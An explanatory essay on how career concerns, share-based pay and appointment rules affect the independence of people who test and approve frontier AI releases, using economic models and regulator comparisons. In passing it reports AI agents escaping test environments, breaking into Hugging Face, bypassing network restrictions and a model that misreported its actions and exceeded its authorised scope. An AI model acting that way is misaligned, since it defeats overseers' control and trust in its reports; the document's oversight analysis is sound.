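# Career incentives and the independence of people who approve AI releases or run safety evaluations

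## Who approves AI releases and who tests the models

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, some of its staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the model for dangerous abilities. A few people then decide whether the company may release it. Such companies are called developers. The largest include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). An evaluator is anyone who tests a model or its safeguards, whether or not the developer employs them. An approver is anyone who decides, or formally recommends, whether a release may go ahead.

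Nearly everyone who approves AI releases or tests the models stands to gain or lose from the result. The developer pays most approvers' salaries. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and many people in both roles will eventually look for another job in the same very small field. Researchers have studied whether similar pressures change the conclusions of financial auditors, patent examiners, drug reviewers, bank supervisors and factory inspectors. They have far more evidence on those groups than on AI, where these jobs are only a few years old. How well the comparison holds depends on what power each person has over an AI release.

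### From the test to the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one process for approving releases, step by step. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Each has a High level, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also calls for safeguards during development.

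When a new model is nearly ready, evaluators run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They should test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI regards even that result as a lower bound.

The evaluator's effort matters a good deal because a low score can come from a weak model or a weak test. Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2024 review, still posted on its log of safety policy changes, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the resulting risk to be low, but nobody could have spotted the gap from the scores alone.

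A public dispute arose in August 2026 over who OpenAI's own testers report to. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risk and divided its work by subject among senior staff elsewhere in the company. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the findings pass through OpenAI's own managers.

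The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory trials. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, what safeguards are in place against it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the standard sets no numerical limit, so the members have to judge how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also wants any further demands they make to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

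The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints members to one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair. Members who want a second term therefore depend on the people whose launch they may have to oppose.

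OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions the state's attorney general attached to her consent. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair may not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit also appoints and removes the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security.

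The committee has sometimes used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, calls the testimony encouraging but points out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. The group also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff to help them oversee the company. The group is not neutral, and the committee may have staff that haven't been disclosed. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a headcount. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board until September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough,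 warns of catastrophic risks*.

The committee's access to information is another weakness. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations. Kolter may now attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, which helps, but much of what a board receives also comes from management.

People who approve AI releases can only consider what staff choose to report, and much can happen before anything reaches a board. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". Whether the committee heard about earlier escapes is unknown.

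OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but the April 2025 text was still in place when the company classed its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

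Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. Staff first wrote a capability report, which had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough below the danger thresholds. The policy also promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a complaint about a release could go to one of the two people who had approved it. Anthropic has since widened its reporting channels.

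A comprehensive rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic mentions no transfer of the release decision in its summary of the changes, though that is weak evidence about who approves releases today. It does describe a larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic means to keep free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trust elects a share of the board that is designed to become a majority over time. Since April 2026, the trustees can also request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. None of these changes lets the trust veto a particular model, and its main source of influence is still its choice of directors.

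Anthropic acknowledges how much judgement its release decisions involve. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Who interprets the results matters much more when an assessment is subjective than when a test gives a plain yes or no.

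Google DeepMind has published less about the people involved. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body had to judge the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate before a model's general release. The framework set no rule for appointing that body's members.

| | OpenAI (framework of April 2025, committee powers of October 2025) | Anthropic (policy of October 2024 to February 2026) | Google DeepMind (framework of 2025) |
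|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, plus outsiders OpenAI invites | Staff, plus outsiders Anthropic invites | Staff, plus outsiders Google DeepMind invites |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability report | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
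| Who may overrule | Safety and Security Committee, full board | Board of directors | Not specified |
| Who appoints them | Leadership appoints the advisory group; the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who choose the chief executive | The company designates the officer; the board, part of which the trust elects, chooses the chief executive | Not specified |

### Outside evaluators

All three developers invite outside evaluators at their own discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible". Most of these evaluators have worked through an interface that lets them query the model and read its answers but not see the developer's internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states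 that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It ended up getting four business days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With so little time, even an honest evaluator can miss things.

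Embedded evaluators, who work within a developer with access close to an employee's, would see far more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, which would leave the decision to others.

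### What public bodies can do

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. They can warn the developer, inform their governments and publish findings, but they have no power to block a release and do not issue licences. The UK institute is part of a government department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate.

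Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model, so its role is closer to that of a regulator that orders recalls than one that licenses drugs.

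American law mostly holds developers to what they have written themselves. Not For Private Gain explains that in California, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, a May 2026 document separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies the relevant parts to legal duties. The campaigners consider the newer document weaker and say it omits, among other things, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If they are right, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the document that carries the penalties.

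No law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before release, according to NPR. Charnock and colleagues list two regulatory texts that come close. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators, but signing is voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 provides for a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply with its requirements. The audit checks a company's conduct and does not test a particular model.

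### Independence and strictness

Independence means reaching and reporting the judgement the evidence supports, regardless of the consequences for the person judging. Accountants have long distinguished two kinds. Independence of mind, which nobody can observe directly, means that no outside interest influences the person's conclusion. Independence of appearance means that an outsider who knew the circumstances would have no good reason to suspect bias. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two directors whom OpenAI added to both of its boards, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. These ties damage the directors' independence of appearance, but they are not evidence of how either man votes.

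Structural independence depends on the rules about who appoints a person, who pays them, and who can dismiss or overrule them. Keeping Kolter off the company's board is a structural protection. The advisory group has little structural independence because its members owe their seats to the leadership they advise. Brundage and colleagues also propose structural protections for auditors of AI companies, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and in auditing. Rules can establish these protections, but they can't guarantee that a person will think independently. A well-protected trustee may share the company's outlook, and an employee with no protection may tell the truth and accept the consequences.

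Strictness is a separate matter. An approver can make two errors. A wrong approval is the release of a model that the developer should have held back, and a needless delay is the holding back of a model that was safe to release. Call the approver's estimate of the chance of severe harm *p*, the cost of a wrong approval *W* and the cost of a needless delay *D*. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pW*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better choice as long as *pW* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, which puts the highest acceptable risk at

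*t* = *D* / (*W* + *D*).

If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, *t* is 1%. An approver with a lower *t* is stricter and, given the same evidence, makes fewer wrong approvals but causes more needless delays. Reducing both requires better evidence. Real choices are messier, because a developer can also release a model to a few customers or add safeguards.

A strict approver may not be independent, because they may be weighing their own costs instead of society's. If a disaster would end an approver's career but a delay would do them no harm, using those private costs in the formula lowers *t* almost to zero. This approver will look admirably tough, but will refuse models that the evidence shows are safe enough.

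Approvers can also make the same decision when only one of them is independent. Suppose the evidence supports a risk estimate of 2%. One approver has a strict limit of 1% but, under pressure to launch, reports 0.5% and approves the release. Another has a looser limit of 5%, honestly reports 2% and also approves. Only the second approver was independent, but counting refusals can't distinguish them because neither refused.

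### Time in post, familiarity and experience

Three lengths of time could affect how people make such judgements, and they are easy to confuse. An evaluator might have worked in testing for ten years, held her present job for two, and just started her first assignment at a particular developer. Her experience, the total time she has done this kind of work for any employer, is ten years. Her time in post is two years. This term also covers how much longer she expects to stay, since a person about to leave may worry about different things from one who has just arrived. Her familiarity is how long or how often she has examined this developer, and she has none yet.

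When someone spends a whole career in one job examining one company, their experience, time in post and familiarity with the company all grow together. If a study of such people finds that long-serving inspectors are more lenient than new ones, researchers can't tell whether the cause is friendship with the company, settled habits or the prospect of retirement. To separate these, they need to study people who have moved. An evaluator who switches from examining one developer to another keeps her experience but has to build familiarity again, and if her employer stays the same, her time in post continues too.

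The difference between time in a role and time at a company matters for anyone writing rules, as OpenAI's advisory group shows. Members serve one-year terms before leadership has to decide again, and OpenAI says it wants to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But the members are OpenAI leaders, so a person in the first month of a first term may have worked at the company for years and may know the team behind the model very well.

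## Blame, reputation and time in post

Colleagues and future employers may judge someone by the AI releases she approves or refuses. If a model she approved does serious harm, they may decide that she was careless or gave in to pressure. If she holds back a model and rivals safely release similar ones, she may seem timid or hard to work with. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way the prospect of such judgements affects people's decisions.

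*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) sets out economists' standard model of career concerns. In the model, nobody knows a manager's ability for certain, not even the manager. Employers see only her results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. They revise their estimate of her ability after each result, and her pay follows the estimate, so she has a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and account for it when they estimate her ability, but if she slacked off, they would mistake the poor results for low ability.

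In the simplest version, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest result. If *h* measures how much employers already know and *k* measures how informative one result is, the latest result has a weight of *k* / (*h* + *k*), and *h* then grows by *k*. If *h* and *k* start out equal, the manager's first result makes up half of the new estimate and her tenth makes up one-eleventh. Early results therefore affect a reputation most, which may be one reason junior forecasters stay close to the consensus. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the paper and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

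Holmström concluded that a manager's career motives can help or harm her employer, depending on how closely her interest in her reputation matches the employer's interest in profit. The public also has a stake in AI releases, and an approver's record is a poor guide to her judgement. If each model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, an approver who says yes to everything will find that about 98 of every 100 models cause none. Her record will look as clean as a careful colleague's, and she will have annoyed fewer people because she blocked no releases.

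### What a wrong approval costs the approver

The earlier formula for the highest acceptable risk also works with an approver's private costs. Replace *W* with *A*, her expected personal cost of a wrong approval, and let *D* now stand for her personal cost of a needless delay. If she is purely self-interested, her threshold is

*p*\* = *D* / (*A* + *D*).

*A* already accounts for the chance that she never faces consequences. She faces them only if the harm comes to light, someone traces it to the release, and people hold her responsible.

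The table uses invented numbers. In the second row, 30% of approvers leave each year and harm takes two years to surface, so 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, are still in post by then. If leavers escape all blame, *A* falls from 3 to 1.47.

| Invented case | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a needless delay | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver is certain to stay | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 30% leave each year and escape all blame | 1.47 | 1 | 40% |
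| 30% leave each year and take half the blame with them | 2.24 | 1 | 31% |
| Costs to society | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Turnover makes the approver more lenient, but most of the gap between her threshold and society's would exist without it. Even an approver who is certain to stay accepts 25 times as much risk as society should, because losing her job and reputation is a far smaller loss than a disaster that kills thousands of people. Keeping her in post longer would therefore fix only a small part of the problem in this example. Detecting harm sooner would also help a little. If harm surfaced after six months, about 84% of approvers would still be in post and the threshold would be 28%.

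These numbers depend on people noticing wrong approvals enough to punish them, and on the punishment ending when the approver leaves. Researchers can check both assumptions in other professions.

### Drug reviewers and the mistakes people see

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a wrong approval is usually easier to see than a needless delay, because doctors can identify patients harmed by a drug, while people who would have benefited from a delayed drug often never find out. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalls a supervisor who refused to sign an approval even though he agreed that the evidence for the drug was compelling. The supervisor worried "how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly", according to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, published on a site critical of the agency. In the formula, *A* is very large for him and *D* is small. Miller considers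 the episode typical, but he is a critic of the agency and this is his own recollection.

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, gives a fuller account of how the agency protects its reputation. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The regulator learns more about a drug by waiting, but political pressure to decide varies from case to case. Carpenter uses the model to explain how large companies could receive favourable treatment from an agency they have not captured, meaning one that does not serve their interests at the public's expense.

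Deadlines can also make delay visible. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the FDA's review deadlines approach. He wanted Congress to pay for more reviewers and rely less on deadlines. A launch date could have the same effect at an AI company. An extra month of testing may pass unnoticed before the date is set, but afterwards everyone working on the launch knows who is holding it up.

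A careful reviewer can also be blamed for bad luck. As *When Public Health Goes Wrong* explains, Carpenter and his co-author Michael Ting argue that the withdrawal of a drug need not mean the regulator made a mistake, because the side effect may have been impossible to detect before approval. A public angry about the injuries may blame the reviewer anyway. Carpenter and Ting (2007) add that a regulator's errors depend partly on what companies choose to submit, and that companies anticipate how the regulator will respond. An AI developer's staff might likewise drop a model that they expect the approver to refuse. If so, a low number of refusals would be weak evidence of leniency.

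There is better evidence on how fast the FDA decides than on how strict it is. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, covers ten studies that mainly measured the speed of the agency's decisions and five on what it decided. The reviewers warn that a finding about speed may not hold for approvals. Fear of blame could make officials slower without making them refuse more drugs in the end. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's 2010 book on the agency, praised his history but found the book less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

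The comparison with AI has other limits. An FDA reviewer works for the government and earns nothing from a drug's sales, while an approver inside an AI developer works for the company that profits from the launch. A drug company also can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. Harm from a model may pass through a user's actions, which makes it harder to trace to the approval than a drug's side effect. The FDA's experience is good reason to think that blame affects decisions, but fear of blame could make an AI approver more lenient if her colleagues mostly notice delays.

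### Utility commissioners and short terms of office

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), by the economist Clare Leaver, studies regulators in that position, the state commissions that control what American electricity companies may charge. When a company's costs fall, its commission should open a review and cut prices. But the company knows its costs better than the commission does. It can complain publicly and prove the mistake if the commission is too tough, but it keeps quiet if the commission is too generous.

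Leaver's model has able and less able commissioners, who all want to make good decisions but also care what their peers and future employers think of them. Able commissioners follow the evidence because they expect tough decisions to prove them right. Less able commissioners are sometimes generous against the evidence because nobody exposes a generous mistake. If they were always generous, a tough decision would mark a commissioner as able, and they would be tempted to make one. They therefore mix generous and tough decisions, and prices are too high too often.

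The rival theory is capture, in which companies win regulators over with bribes. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* points out that a bribe can be any perk or future favour. Capture should be easier when commissioners serve long terms, because trust has time to build. The capture theory therefore predicts fewer reviews under long terms, while Leaver's theory predicts more, especially when costs are falling.

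Leaver's data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In her 2007 working paper, a term of six years instead of five is associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise is about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. The extra year is also associated with a drop of about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour in household prices. Leaver estimates that this saves each household roughly $20 a year, but she assumes annual use of about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. An American home typically uses around a third of that, so the true saving was probably under $10.

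Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during those years, and the average term in these states fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies there facing a new review in a given year fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 24.5% in states that kept long terms. The difference between the two falls is large, but it is based on very few states and is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

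Commissioners with longer terms may also open more reviews because they have had time to learn the job. Leaver's best evidence against this is that reviews fell as soon as states shortened the terms, although sitting commissioners were as experienced as before. She accepts that a cleaner test would follow individuals and compare people with equal experience but different amounts of time left. Another weakness is that the records often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for the review. If company requests explained the result, longer terms should have gone with higher prices, but she found lower prices.

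### Whether leavers escape blame

Leaver assumes the opposite of the invented example. Her commissioners enjoy having made a good decision only while they remain in office, but their reputation stays with them for the rest of their lives. With a term of *T* years and a yearly discount rate of *i*, the weight of reputation relative to doing a good job is

1 / [(1 + *i*)^(*T* + 1) − 1].

At an illustrative discount rate of 5%, that weight is about 2.5 for a six-year term, 2.9 for a five-year term and 9.8 for a one-year term. Someone who will soon be looking for work has more reason to worry about what people outside the job think of her.

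Short terms make people more lenient in both cases, but for opposite reasons. The approver in the invented example stops caring about a disaster because she expects to be gone, while the commissioner in Leaver's model cares too much about complaints because she expects to need another job. If leavers escape blame, a developer could record who recommended each release and review those decisions years later. If complaints are the problem, someone has to publicise lenient mistakes as well as harsh ones. Leaver suggests independent public audits and support for groups on the other side, such as consumers. She also favours longer terms and some appointments of older career officials, but does not recommend jobs for life.

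Like Leaver's commissioners, members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can face objections sooner for being too strict than for being too lenient. If a member wants to stop a launch, the product team and the company's leaders can object the same day, but if she is too lenient, nobody may have reason to object until something goes wrong. Members serve one-year terms, but they are OpenAI leaders who will probably stay at the company afterward, whereas a commissioner has to find another job. Pleasing colleagues may therefore matter more to them than their reputation outside the company.

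Outside evaluators who want to build a reputation may exaggerate risks. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings attract attention from journalists and on social media, and that a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Developers can benefit too, because a dangerous ability is also impressive. Leicht presents no data to support his argument. He also notes that evaluators rarely recommend for or against a release. That makes it hard to say later that they were wrong, which weakens the penalty for a false alarm.

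### Who has held the posts

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people with the final say have stayed much longer than most of the people leading safety work. The table gives the publicly known dates.

| Company and post | Person | Time in post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chief executive | Sam Altman | Since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 |
| OpenAI, chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | Since September 2024 |
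| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to 2025 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety chief | Johannes Heidecke | Left before David Robinson |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | In post by August 2026 |
| OpenAI, lead writer of the safety reports published at launch | David Robinson | Resigned after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 |
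| Anthropic, chief executive | Dario Amodei | Since 2021 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | About a year, to October 2024 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 |
| Anthropic, adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Holden Karnofsky | Full-time from January 2025 |

If harm from a release took two years to surface, Altman and Amodei would probably still be in their jobs to answer for it, but whoever was head of preparedness at the time of the release might well have moved on. The invented departure rate of 30% a year therefore looks plausible for some safety leads and far too high for the chief executives. Too few people hold these jobs for anyone to calculate a reliable rate.

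Madry, Quiñonero Candela and McCandlish each left their post for other work at the same company, where colleagues could still hold them to account. Outsiders would find that harder, because they rarely learn what a particular adviser recommended.

Robinson left OpenAI publicly. According to Mint, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and that many former colleagues at OpenAI and its rivals had reached similar conclusions. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Resigning distanced Robinson from future launches, but he also reminded readers that he had led the writing of the reports for past ones. His case suggests that a senior safety figure can remain visible after leaving, though he resigned in protest and has not had to answer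 for an approval that went wrong.

### Pressure over thresholds at Anthropic

Karnofsky has described the pressures on such decisions from his own experience. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. The previous version had two high thresholds, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one for automating AI research. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed either, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he worried this could do extreme damage to the company for little public benefit.

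He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He also felt pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Under the old policy, one of the possible answers had very serious consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an approver has *A* = 3 and that an automatic pause raises her *D* from 1 to 9. Her threshold rises from 25% to 75%. A rule that looks stricter can therefore make the person applying it more lenient. The formula takes *p*, the estimated risk, as given, but Karnofsky also describes pressure on the risk assessment itself. Anthropic made its admittedly subjective judgment on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the policy rewrite.

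Anthropic has adopted burdensome safety measures on uncertain evidence before. In May 2025 it activated a set of stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months of further work, including a randomised trial, failed to produce compelling evidence that the risk was high. But ASL-3 was achievable, whereas Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next level's requirements in time without a pause or something close to one.

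The new policy is meant to make honest answers easier to give. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that describe the level of risk, whatever it is, without automatically triggering a pause. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards safety goals. As an example of how publicity can help, he says that when staff consider weakening a safeguard, someone often points out that Anthropic will have to explain the change in its next report. This makes a lenient decision more visible, which is close to what Leaver recommends.

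It is less clear how far to trust this account. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and the pressure he describes is one of his main arguments for it. But the admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it more believable. GovAI describes the same incentive not to declare thresholds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but only while setting out the reasons for the update, and it doesn't independently confirm the incentive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Another complained that people were ignoring "obvious financial conflicts of interest".

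Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, accepts that the pressure was real but thinks the trouble is that companies write their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky wants to make honest answers easier to give, while Gallagher wants independent verification and outside standards. Both could help, but an honest answer does little good if the company can ignore it, and an outsider who depends on the company may feel the same pressure as its staff.

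### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting back to the user.

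The model was better in other ways, such as being less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends (*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI announced the decision shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products, so the timing was inconvenient. The decision is therefore a counterexample to the claim that commercial pressure always wins.

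Public incidents may well have made a wrong approval worse for the approver. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September another agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused training and other work involving tool use for its most capable models. An experimental model had also accessed an Australian health system's database. GPT-6.1 Astra's main flaw, going beyond its authorised scope, resembled the behaviour in those incidents. If a released model had caused a similar incident, people would have asked why OpenAI had ignored its own tests. In the invented example, if that prospect raised *A* from 3 to 12, the approver's threshold would fall from 25% to about 8%.

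But the same decision makes sense without any change in *A*. The tests raised *p* by giving OpenAI direct evidence that this model was worse than the last one. The delay may also have done less harm than usual because customers could keep using the predecessor. The incidents could have affected *p* too, by showing staff that such behaviour leads to real break-ins outside the laboratory. If so, staff were learning from evidence, as an independent approver should.

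Neither Rai nor Digital Trends identifies who made the final decision, so it is unclear whose reputation was at stake. The decision fits the idea that visible incidents make approvers stricter, but we can't tell from a single refusal whether the cause was fear of blame or a worse test result. OpenAI could help show which it was by publishing both models' scores on the same tests and the standard it applied before July.

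## Pay, shares and dismissal inside developers

AI developers give their technical staff, usually including safety staff, much of their pay in shares. A successful release can raise the value of those shares, and refusing a release can lower it. An employee who tests or approves models can also lose her job, and with it any shares she has not yet earned.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

Technology companies usually promise a new employee a set number of shares and hand them over gradually, a process called vesting. In a typical four-year award, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest follow in monthly or quarterly instalments. An employee who leaves, willingly or not, normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. While a company is private, staff can usually sell even their vested shares only when the company allows it. Many companies occasionally arrange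 for staff to sell shares to investors, in what is called a tender offer.

Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in unvested shares and finds a problem that would delay a launch. If the delay cuts the share price by 1%, she loses $20,000. If reporting the problem also raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, she loses another $100,000 on average (5% of $2 million). The numbers are invented, but they show how fear of dismissal can outweigh the effect on the share price. One evaluator's finding could easily lower her chance of keeping her job by several percentage points, while it will rarely move the value of a huge company by several per cent.

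Vested shares make the share price matter more relative to dismissal, because she would keep them if she were dismissed but they would still lose value if the price fell. If she had another $8 million in vested shares, the 1% fall would cost her $100,000 in total, as much as the added risk of dismissal. Leaders who joined early may own far more. The share price therefore probably matters most to the people who make the final decision, while job security probably matters most to the people who run the tests.

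The example overstates the cost of dismissal in one way, because she could find other work. Say her award was worth $500,000 when she received it and has since quadrupled. If a new employer offers her $500,000 in shares for the same period, dismissal costs her $1.5 million, and the extra 5 percentage points of risk cost her an expected $75,000, still nearly four times the price effect. Dismissal costs employees most when the share price has risen quickly, since a new employer has little reason to match the gain.

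Her shares also give her a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower their price. If a harmful release would cut the price by 10%, wrongly approving one would cost her $200,000. If she considers only the effects on the share price, the highest risk she would accept under the earlier formula is 20,000 / (200,000 + 20,000), or about 9%. If she also adds the $100,000 for the risk of dismissal to the cost of a delay, the highest risk she would accept rises to 37.5%.

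### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people in AI safety have proposed that developers pay risk evaluators entirely in cash, with total pay equal to their colleagues'. Evaluators would then lose no money if holding back a model lowered the share price. Few employees do this work, so a developer that raises billions of dollars could afford the cash. Deciding whom to include would be harder, because company leaders and safety researchers also influence releases. An engineer who moved into testing would also keep her old shares unless the company bought them.

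Paying her in cash instead of shares would remove the price effect, but it would reduce her fear of dismissal only if the company paid her as she earned it. With a $2 million cash bonus due in four years, she would have as much to lose as she did with the shares. Even on an ordinary monthly salary, she might worry about losing a job that pays better than her next one.

An evaluator's shares can make her warnings more credible, because her colleagues have good reason to think she means it when she recommends a delay that will cost her $100,000. But the same cost will deter some warnings. Imagine 100 models, ten of them dangerous. With no money at stake, an evaluator warns about nine of the dangerous models and nine of the safe ones, so half of her warnings are right. With a large shareholding, she speaks up only when she is nearly certain, and warns about four dangerous models and one safe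 one. Now 80% of her warnings are right, but she misses six dangerous models instead of one. A manager who doubts a warning can ask for the evidence or have a second team repeat the test, which seems a much better check than making the evaluator pay.

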